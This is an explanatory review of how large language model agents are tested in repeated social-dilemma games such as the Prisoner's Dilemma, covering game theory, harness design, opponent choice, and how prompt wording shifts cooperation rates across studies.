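# Testing language-model agents in repeated social-dilemma games: how prompts, payoffs and answer formats shape the results

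## Social dilemmas and how a language model is made to play them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so than if everyone cooperates. Examples include overfishing and a shared kitchen that nobody cleans. Social scientists have long studied these dilemmas by having people play small games with fixed rules and numerical payoffs. Researchers now have large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chat assistants, play these games too. They describe the game to the model in words, ask it for a move, tell it what the other player did, and ask again. The model's cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which it picks the cooperative move, which may not be a reliable measure of how cooperative the model is.

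It is harder to say whether the number can be read that way, because a model receives the game only as text that a researcher wrote. A high or low rate may come from the payoffs and the other player's conduct, or from a phrase in the instructions. Telling these causes apart takes a little game theory and some knowledge of the software that connects the model to the game.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

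The best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players and two moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name. In the story, two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

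Four payoffs define a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. Researchers often also require that 2R exceed T + S. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments with people, explains that otherwise two players could take turns exploiting each other and earn at least as much as by cooperating steadily. With the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, taking turns yields each player an average of 2.5 points a round, while steady cooperation yields 3.

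| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Your own payoff comes first in each cell.)

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. A player can work this out from the payoffs alone, without judging how clever or kind the other player is. But when both players defect, they get 1 point each, whereas they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

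### When the game repeats

Repeating a game with earlier moves visible should encourage cooperation, because players can reward it and punish defection. In theory, though, this effect disappears if both players know which round is last. In a ten-round game, both defect in round ten because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee that this will happen whatever they do in round nine, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, carries back to the first round. Each player therefore ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would each get if both cooperated throughout.

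The backward-induction argument requires more of the players than the one-round argument, because each must expect the other to follow the same chain of reasoning. A player who doubts that the other will do so may have a selfish reason to cooperate early on. People do not play as the induction prescribes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions informal experiments by Howard Raiffa, included in his 1951 report, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects played that way. An LLM agent that cooperates in a game of announced length therefore departs from the textbook solution, as people do, and its cooperation alone does not show whether it missed the induction or expected the other player to miss it.

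An uncertain end changes the calculation. The usual method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette trace to a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, is to decide at random after each round whether there will be another. The players know the probability of continuing, written δ. Suppose both follow a rule known as Grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

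R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting are each worth 6 points. At 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 points and defecting 8. At 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 points and defecting about 5.3.

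This threshold applies to the harshest possible punishment, and gentler rules need a longer expected future to sustain cooperation. One gentler rule, Tit-for-Tat, opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 and 0 in turn, and steady cooperation earns at least as much only if δ is two thirds or higher. Cooperation isn't guaranteed even above the threshold, because if each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting forever is still the best reply, however likely the game is to continue. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a paper on people playing the repeated game against robots, notes that a significant proportion of experimental subjects always defect even where Grim trigger could support cooperation.

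How often people cooperate also depends on practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round, for payoffs with a somewhat smaller temptation than the ones used here. In a person's first repeated game, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased the estimate only from 49% to 62%. In the fifteenth game, the same change increased it from 20% to 81%. This makes LLM agents hard to compare with people, because an agent that begins each run with an empty history has had no practice within the experiment. Its training text very probably included the game, though, since a Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" returned 49,600 results in 2018.

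### More players and more complicated worlds

Two other games are common in this literature. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of LLM agents in social dilemmas, uses a three-player version. Its payoffs work as if each player starts with one unit, contributions are multiplied by 1.5, and all three players share the result equally. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to its contributor, so defection dominates, as it does with two players. Each player ends with 1.5 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but a lone free-rider among contributors gets 2.

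In a shared-resource game, the players draw on a stock that renews itself. One setting in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double in number, so five fishers can take ten tons each per month indefinitely. If they take more, the stock shrinks.

The phrase "sequential social dilemma" has a strict sense and a loose one. The strict sense comes from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They objected that games like the Prisoner's Dilemma treat cooperation as a single move, whereas people outside the laboratory cooperate over time, through many small actions and to varying degrees. In their game Gathering, two players move around a grid collecting apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play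 after two hits. A policy (a complete rule for choosing actions from what the player observes) counts as defecting if it fires at the rival often enough, though no single step is a defection.

To test whether such a world contains a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues play cooperative and defecting policies against each other and record the long-run payoffs of each pairing in a two-by-two table as R, P, S and T. The world qualifies if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S. This definition is a little broader than the Prisoner's Dilemma because it also includes games in which players have only one motive to defect, either greed for T or fear of S.

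Cleanup is another standard example. Apples regrow only while a river is clean enough. Any player can clean it at some sacrifice, and everyone benefits. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) credits Cleanup to Hughes and colleagues (2018) and tests language models on both games by having them write programs that play. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such environments for training artificial agents, also keeps to the strict sense.

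In the loose sense, a sequential social dilemma is any social dilemma that lasts more than one round. Most of the evidence on LLM agents fits only this definition. It comes from repeated matrix games, meaning games that a payoff table like the one above describes completely, and especially from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Choices in these games are easier to interpret because naming one of two moves takes no navigation skill, whereas an agent that gathers few apples on a grid may be generous or just bad at finding its way around. But as Leibo and colleagues pointed out, a table with two moves cannot represent half-hearted cooperation, or cooperation that an agent intends but carries out badly.

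### One round inside a harness

A language model takes in text and returns text. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agent" for models that reason, act and interact. In a matrix game, a surrounding program turns the model's text into actions. That program and its prompts together form the harness. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) prints its harness in full, which makes that harness a useful example. It runs a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

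At the start of each round, the program assembles a prompt. Many models accept it in two parts, a system prompt for standing instructions and a user message for the current request. Researchers must decide what goes in each part, and Ye and colleagues list this choice among the things worth varying.

| Step | What happens in this harness | Where the experimenter's wording or judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
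| Persona | The prompt opens with two sentences describing a "strategic participant" who wants to maximise long-term payoff | Wording: the character, its goal and the layout of the description |
| Rules | The prompt gives the number of rounds, the two moves, the four payoff outcomes and a line about the opponent | Wording: the name of the game, the labels for the moves, the order of the outcomes |
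| History | The prompt lists the moves and payoffs of all earlier rounds | Wording: a table or sentences, with or without running totals |
| Answer request | The prompt asks for JSON (named fields in braces) with an action first and a short reason second | Wording: the fields, their order and the permitted answers |
| Reply | The model generates text | Judgement: settings that control how random the output is |
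| Parser | The program looks for a valid action in the reply; after one failed retry it records Defect | Judgement: what counts as an answer and what to do without one |
| Payoff | The program looks up both moves in the payoff table | None, once the table is fixed |
| Updated history | The program adds the round to the record for the next prompt | Wording again: results return to the model in the format chosen for the history |

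When two LLM agents play each other, the program queries each one once per round. Each prompt gives the history from that agent's side, so "you" in one prompt is "the other agent" in the other. Neither agent receives the other's current move before choosing. Each run lasts ten rounds, after which the program computes the cooperation rate and the average payoff. Ye and colleagues make 30 runs for each condition.

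In this loop, only the payoff table and the rules about who moves when and who knows what belong to the game in the game theorist's sense. Almost everything else is wording that somebody chose. The persona includes instructions to study the opponent "for exploitable patterns" and to stay competitive. The task instruction, which comes just before the history, calls for "a reasonable action", and the word "Defect" is hardly neutral. Another researcher could call the moves Option A and Option B without changing the payoff table. Such a payoff-preserving change keeps the players, actions, information and payoffs the same, so a player who reasoned only from these would behave as before. But a language model has access to them only through the words. An earlier position paper by the same four authors, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026),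 points out that agents receive the simulation through text and interface structure, and that small variations in a prompt can substantially change what a model writes.

Some edits that look like changes of wording also change the game. Announcing the number of rounds is an example, because backward induction depends on knowing it. Changing the line about the opponent can also matter. In this harness, an agent facing a scripted player reads that its opponent follows a fixed policy, without being told which one, while an agent facing another model reads that the other player is a model with the same prompt framing. A sensible player might act differently in the two cases.

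The parser can also affect the result. This one records Defect when it cannot read a reply, so a model that often writes malformed JSON would appear uncooperative even if it never chose to defect.

### What the games are for

Some researchers run these tests because LLM agents will increasingly have to deal with other agents. Tewolde and colleagues give financial trading and commerce between agents as examples. They complain that they could find only two benchmarks on multi-agent systems among the hundreds on popular leaderboards in April 2026. In their own experiments, recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. For this purpose, how an agent behaves when deployed matters much more than what a person would have done. Tests should therefore use the agent's real instructions, the kinds of counterpart it will meet, and the rewordings that different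 users will introduce.

Other researchers want to use the agents as stand-ins for people, either to study how cooperation or social norms arise or to try out a policy before applying it to people. For this, they need to compare the agents' behavior with human data from the same game. Ye and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate requirement from robustness, because a simulation could produce the same results under every wording and still fail to match how people behave.

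The one-shot result of Tewolde and colleagues would mean different things to the two groups. If an agent always defects, that is important to know before letting it negotiate purchases. For someone who wants a model of human players, it shows that the agent is a poor one, because people sometimes cooperate even in a single round, as *Facing the Grim Truth* notes.

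## Opponents, length of play and scores

Readers can interpret a cooperation rate only if they know who the other player was, how long the game lasted and what the agent knew about both. For example, an agent that defects in all ten rounds against a scripted defector earns the maximum possible score. Against Tit-for-Tat, the same agent earns less than half of the points available. In self-play with an announced last round, defecting in every round is the textbook solution. Researchers fix these conditions, and choose how to score the agent, before they vary the prompt.

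### Scripted opponents and self-play

Ye and colleagues run their ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in two ways. In one, an LLM agent plays separate games against four fixed opponents: Tit-for-Tat, Always-Cooperate, Always-Defect and Random, which picks either move with equal probability. In the other, two agents with the same set-up play each other. They test OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek version 3.2. They run each condition 30 times at a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low setting for the randomness of a model's output. When they compare two prompts, the runs share random seeds, so the Random opponent, for example, should make the same moves under both.

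Since the prompt gives the number of rounds, backward induction predicts constant defection in self-play. This prediction doesn't apply to the scripted games, because the scripts don't use backward induction. Against Tit-for-Tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. Constant cooperation earns 30 and constant defection 14. Against the other three scripts, constant defection earns the most, since their moves don't depend on the agent's.

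A player that knew which script it faced and wanted only points would cooperate in 90% of rounds against Tit-for-Tat and in none against the others. Its average cooperation rate across the four opponents would be 22.5%, which looks like plain selfishness but includes nine rounds of cooperation with the only opponent that rewards cooperation.

The real agent has a harder job because the prompt doesn't reveal the opponent's script. An opponent that has cooperated three times in a row could be Always-Cooperate or Tit-for-Tat, and the agent can tell them apart only by defecting. With these payoffs, defecting once and then returning to cooperation loses one point against Tit-for-Tat, whereas discovering an unconditional cooperator lets the agent earn two extra points in every remaining round by defecting. Good play may well include an early test, even though the defection lowers the agent's cooperation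 rate.

An advantage of scripted opponents is that only one side of the game can change. In self-play, a new prompt alters both players, and each then reacts to the other, which can enlarge or shrink the prompt's effect. Self-play is also weak evidence of how an agent treats opponents other than copies of itself. Tewolde and colleagues address this by matching their six models in every possible combination, so each model's score reflects a mixed population.

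### How long the game lasts

The games in that benchmark, CoopEval, are the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

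In single-round play, the models generally defect, except for the older GPT-4o, which cooperates about half the time but free-rides in roughly 80% of public goods decisions. Tewolde and colleagues then let the same players meet repeatedly, with a 0.8 probability of another round after each one. Games last five rounds on average, and players cannot reason backward from a known final round. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation, the average rises from 0.07 in single-round play to 0.59 in repeated play.

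The effect is large, given that the payoff table stays the same. It also depends on which models are in the population. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others, the figure for repeated play rose to 0.99. Much of the shortfall in the mixed population therefore came from particular models, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B earned the least.

In CoopEval's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, varying the continuation probability across three settings from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference. With its payoffs (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1), Grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any probability of 0.5 or higher. All three settings are above this threshold, so the test can't show that the models ignore the future. A probability below the threshold, such as 0.3, would have been more informative.

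Longer games also give an agent more history to read. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play games of 100 rounds and repeated each game 100 times. These models are now old, but few studies have checked so carefully whether a model can follow the game. In every round of three full games, the researchers asked questions about the rules (the lowest payoff in a round), the history (what a player did in round 5) and the current totals. Accuracy on most questions was between 80% and 100%.

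An earlier version of the prompt left out the running totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the history itself and did much worse on questions about totals. Printing the totals brought it close to a perfect score. Without these questions, a researcher could easily have mistaken bad arithmetic for a strategic choice. Correct answers are only a minimum, because a model can report a payoff correctly and still not use it when choosing a move.

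In the same study, Llama 2 learned to defect against Always-Defect within about five to ten rounds. If the prompt contained the entire history, the model soon began cooperating again and was cooperating fully by the second half of the game, a problem that a short game would have missed. If the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suspect the cause is a general preference for positive words combined with trouble extracting information from long prompts. The length of the history did not affect Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in this way, so the result is a reason to test a model's memory but not evidence that current models share the fault.

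### When the partner changes

When partners change every round, a player can still have a selfish reason to cooperate if new partners can see its record. CoopEval includes two versions of this arrangement under the name Reputation. In the first, agents see what their new partner did in recent rounds. In the second, they also see what that partner's earlier partners had done, which helps them tell a player who exploits others from one who punishes exploiters.

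Cooperation fell sharply, and the average payoff dropped from 0.59 with a constant partner to 0.32 in the first version of Reputation and 0.23 in the second. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium both with constant partners and in the second version, if the game is likely enough to continue. Since the incentives do not rule out cooperation, the difference must come from how the agents handle the situation. The change of partner may not be the only cause, because the prompt also becomes longer and more complicated, and the second version, which gives agents more information, had the lower payoff.

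Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, which suggests that agents did little to reward past cooperation. However, partners have no history only at the start of the game, so any general decline in cooperation over the game would also contribute to this difference.

People tend to cooperate less when partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models with an earlier human experiment, in which cooperation was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, while Microsoft's Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). I would put little weight on the individual figures.

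 Each model played a single 100-round trial per condition, and one agent without memory stood in for the whole stream of new partners.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They recreated a large human experiment where each participant played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with several neighbours on a network. In one condition the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other the experimenters rewired the links every round. On a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, rewiring lowered human cooperation from 40.5% to 32.2%, but raised cooperation among agents running a Llama 4 model from 31.4% to 36.1%. On a regular grid, both people and agents cooperated less after rewiring. So an agent population can respond to a change of partners as people do in one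 setting and in the opposite way in another.

### Writing the whole strategy in advance

All these agents choose one move per call. A researcher can instead ask a model for a complete strategy and run it as a program. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* because earlier work had found that models choosing move by move miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies them. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o then translated every description into Python, and the programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

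With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds, practically the same as its cooperative ones. Both kinds usually opened with cooperation and then followed something like Tit-for-Tat. The aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent. They outscored the cooperative strategies by 2.09 points a round to 1.55, but two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each. Researchers who report "performance" therefore have to specify whether they mean beating the opponent or earning a high score.

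*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups of up to 256 players. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three group dilemmas, under instructions to favour either the player or the group. This time each model turned its own strategy descriptions into code, and the researchers kept any program that ran, even if its strategic logic was faulty.

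A program can be examined far more thoroughly than a model that must be called for every move. For a four-player game of seven rounds, the researchers ran each strategy against every possible history of the other players' cooperation. There are only 5,461 such histories, because a player sees how many of the other three cooperated but not which ones. This showed almost everything the strategy would do, including in situations that ordinary play might never reach.

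They also simulated users who copy the model and instruction that seem to earn others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. But group size also changes the incentives. In their public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of four, but only one thirty-second in a group of 64. In that game, at least, members of the larger group have a much stronger reason to free-ride, so the result is weak evidence that models have more trouble cooperating in large groups.

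Gallego applies the idea to Gathering and Cleanup, grid worlds where players collect apples and, in Cleanup, also keep a river clean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write a program, see how it performs and revise it three times. The programs have access to the full state of the world and ready-made pathfinding functions, so clumsy navigation is less likely to be mistaken for selfishness. However, all ten players run the same program, and the model is instructed to maximise the average reward per player. No player has a different program to exploit, so the task is mostly a coordination problem, such as deciding how many players should clean at a given moment.

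In Cleanup, too little cleaning leaves too few apples and too much wastes effort, but both mistakes can produce the same average reward. When Gallego also gave the models group measures, including how equally the players shared the rewards and how long the apples lasted, Gemini's total reward per step rose from 1.79 to 2.75. With these measures, the models wrote programs that sent more players to clean as pollution increased.

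A written strategy lets someone inspect a model's plan before deployment, but it doesn't show whether the same model would follow that plan if it had to choose again each round, with a growing history in its prompt. Llama 2's return to cooperation against a constant defector is the kind of failure that a fixed program would hide. The prompt's wording also affects a written strategy only once, when the model writes it, while a move-by-move agent reads the wording again every round. Evidence from one method therefore can't establish how sensitive an agent is to prompt wording under the other.

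### What the cooperation rate leaves out

Suppose one agent plays Always-Cooperate and another plays Tit-for-Tat, each for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The two agents will have the same cooperation rate and the same payoff. Their behavior would differ only if the partner defected. Always-Cooperate would let a defector exploit it indefinitely, while Tit-for-Tat would stop cooperating after one round.

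A better description records how often the agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round: both cooperated, only the agent did, only the opponent did, or neither did. The table gives these responses for five well-known strategies, with the cooperation rates they would produce over ten rounds. Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. All five strategies except Always-Defect open with cooperation.

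| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the agent did | After only the opponent did | After neither did | Rate against Always-Cooperate | Rate against Always-Defect | Expected rate against Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 100% | 10% | 55% |
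| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| Always-Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the five strategies are indistinguishable against a cooperator. An Always-Defect opponent separates some of them, but not Tit-for-Tat from Grim trigger, and a Random opponent does not separate Tit-for-Tat from Win-Stay Lose-Shift. The conditional responses separate all five. In a test of prompt sensitivity, a new wording could turn a Tit-for-Tat player into an unconditional cooperator without changing its cooperation rate in self-play.

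Estimating these measures requires enough observations of each outcome. Thirty runs of ten rounds contain 270 transitions between rounds, but if an agent always cooperates with Always-Cooperate, all 270 follow mutual cooperation, and the agent's responses to the other three outcomes remain unknown. Using varied opponents helps, as does reporting the number of observations behind each figure.

Fontana and colleagues used opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which varied from 0 to 1 across opponents. Besides the overall cooperation rate, they measured whether a model defected first, whether it retaliated, whether it forgave and whether it defected after the opponent had cooperated ("troublemaking"). Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it cooperated in nearly 100%. The researchers describe its behaviour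 as exploitative.

Yet they also found that the best match for Llama 3's play was Grim trigger, a strategy that never defects first. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, a Grim-trigger player would cooperate for about ten rounds out of 100, then defect for the rest in response to a single defection. Most of those defections would come just after the opponent had cooperated, so they would count as troublemaking. Llama 3's low cooperation rate could therefore come from exploiting the opponent or from retaliating for an earlier defection, and the label "exploitative" fits only the first explanation.

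The networked experiment shows how much an average cooperation rate can conceal. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models and chose the Llama 4 model because its overall cooperation was closest to the human data, so some agreement on that measure resulted from the selection. Like the human participants, its agents cooperated less after the first rounds, and their cooperation then stabilised. On the grid with fixed neighbours, cooperation averaged 29.1% for the agents and 36.8% for people.

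Cooperation rates varied much more among people than among agents. On that grid, the standard deviation of individual rates was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for agents. The researchers also compared the human data with hypothetical players who had no strategy and cooperated at random, all with the same probability. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, these random players reproduced the distribution of human cooperation rates better than the language model did, although they had an advantage because the researchers had set their probability of cooperating to the human average.

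For a player with several neighbours, the conditional measure is the probability of cooperating given the share of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round, calculated separately for players who had themselves cooperated or defected in that round. In the human experiment, this probability varied roughly linearly with the share of cooperating neighbours. The agents' responses were often steeper, and on the grid, their response after defecting had the opposite slope to that of humans. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some curves closer to the human data but did not remove the mismatch.

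The payoffs in this experiment were unusual, which limits how far the result generalizes. A player facing a defector scored zero whether they cooperated or defected. This breaks the strict ordering T > R > P > S and gives players less reason to defect than in the harness of Ye and colleagues. But people and agents faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone cannot explain why the two groups responded differently to their neighbours.

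## How the wording of the rules changes play

Rewording the rules while keeping the payoffs fixed tests whether a cooperation rate depends on the game or on its description, provided the new wording still describes the same game.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give a formal condition for this. Let uᵢ(a₁, a₂) be player i's payoff when the two players choose actions a₁ and a₂. A retelling f may rename the actions, so let ℓᵢ(aᵢ) be the new name of player i's action. The retelling is payoff-equivalent if each action has exactly one new name and, for every pair of actions,

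uᵢᶠ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂).

Anyone can check this by translating the new names back and comparing the two payoff tables cell by cell. But the condition covers only actions and payoffs, so a rewording that changes what the players know could still meet it.

Most rewordings give the players a new story, rename the moves, or add or remove the name "Prisoner's Dilemma". In a new story, the players might be chief executives or old friends. When the moves are renamed, defecting might become "exploiting" or just "Y". Translating the prompt or displaying the payoffs differently can also leave the game itself unchanged.

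The relationship between the players, the labels for their actions and the name of the game could each plausibly affect how a model trained on human writing plays. In that writing, friends compromise more often than rival executives do. The label "Exploit" carries a moral judgement that "Y" doesn't. Naming a famous game may lead the model to reproduce the standard advice on how to play it, whatever payoffs the prompt gives.

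### The same games among executives and friends

People also respond to how a game is described. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, in which people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its label suggested a community or a market.

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in five settings: a business meeting between chief executives, a conversation between friends, an international summit, an environmental negotiation and a team talk. The models played four games in each setting, and every combination of model, game and setting ran 300 times, for 18,000 decisions in all.

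The four games put the payoffs T, R, P and S in different orders, so the best move differs between them. In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperation earns more whatever the other player does. The best reply in Snowdrift, also called Chicken, is the opposite of the other player's move, while in the Stag Hunt it is the same move. The table gives cooperation rates first in the business setting and then among friends. The rates are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them off published charts.

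| Game | Best move for a player who wants only points | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | Opposite of the other player's | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | Same as the other player's | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | Cooperate | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

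In the business setting, GPT-4's choices depended heavily on the payoffs. It never cooperated in two of the games and always cooperated in another. In the setting about friends, it cooperated almost every time in all four games, so the payoffs made no visible difference. A researcher who had used only the friendly story could have concluded that GPT-4 could not tell the games apart.

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) summarises the original study as finding GPT-3.5 highly sensitive to context and weak at strategic reasoning, yet GPT-3.5's rates move the least in the table. Both descriptions are fair, because the story affected its rates more than the game did, but both affected them less than they affected GPT-4's. Changing the story moved GPT-3.5's rates by about 22 points on average, while its rates in the four games differed by only about 10 points within the business setting.

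The friendly version may change more than the story. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe it as a conversation between friends "aiming for compromise", which is close to an instruction, so a model that compromises may be doing as it was asked. The payoffs stay the same, but the model may now have a second goal besides earning points.

All three models are now several generations old, so these figures are historical. They are still the clearest example of how much the story around a game can change a model's choices when the payoffs stay the same.

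### Turning the shift into a score

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use the business and friends results to illustrate a measure they call strategic robustness. It compares the distributions of actions that a model produces under different wordings. For model M and game G it is

R(M, G) = 1 − max JS(π_f, π_f′) / log 2,

where π_f is the distribution of actions under wording f and the maximum runs over all pairs of wordings. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. To compute it, take the average m of distributions p and q, then average the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from m:

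JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

With two actions, JS lies between 0 and log 2, so R lies between 0 and 1. R is 1 when the model acts identically under every wording and 0 when at least one pair of wordings produces completely opposite behaviour.

The robustness scale isn't linear. GPT-4's jump from 0% to 99% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives an appropriately low score of about 0.05. But GPT-3.5's rise from 9% to 32% in the same game still gives about 0.93, even though its cooperation rate more than tripled. A score above 0.9 therefore doesn't show that wording is unimportant. The shift in percentage points is easier to interpret and should be reported with the score.

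Averaged over the three models and four games, the published robustness is 0.783, and cooperation rises by 30.7 percentage points from business to friends. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues calculated both figures from the rates they had read off the charts, without new model runs, and shrank every effect by 30% as a deliberately cautious assumption. Without the shrinkage, the same rates give a robustness of about 0.69 and a rise of about 44 points.

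They make clear that the 30% is not an estimate of how badly anyone might misread a chart. The narrow 95% interval around the rise (0.297 to 0.316) doesn't cover that error either, because it comes from resampling the reconstructed counts. The calculation shows that the effect would have the same direction even if the original figures were greatly exaggerated, but it adds no evidence about models beyond the 2023 experiment.

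Robustness scores are also hard to compare across studies that test different numbers of wordings. Because the formula takes a maximum, adding another wording can lower a model's score or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. A researcher who tries ten wordings will therefore tend to report a less robust model than one who tries two. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues used two of the five original settings, so a score from all five could only be equal or lower.

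High robustness doesn't imply good play. An agent that defects in every game under every wording scores a perfect 1, including in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting is a mistake.

### Three descriptions of one repeated game

In a more recent study, Ye and colleagues used a repeated game, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They kept the plain version of the persona and wrote the rules in three ways. The canonical version names the game and uses the usual labels. The moralized version offers a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". The risk version presents cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as "riskier but potentially higher reward". All three give the same four payoffs.

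The table shows how much cooperation changed in self-play, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Change of wording | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical to moralized | +19.3* | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2* |
| Canonical to risk | +4.7 | +3.3* | −7.5 | −6.7* |
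| Moralized to risk | −14.7* | +2.5 | +1.5 | −8.8* |

The largest shifts between wordings are 19.3 points for GPT-5.2, 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.8 for DeepSeek. Gemini's shift is the second largest but isn't statistically significant, because its runs varied too much for 30 per condition to show whether the difference is real. The comparison that produces the largest shift also differs between models, so no single wording is the "cooperative" one for all of them.

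In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, the same researchers had called higher cooperation under the moralized wording their most consistent pattern. That analysis used GPT-5.2 as its main model and did not correct for multiple comparisons. In the corrected results, the moralized wording reliably raises cooperation above the canonical wording's level only in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's gain is about 2 points.

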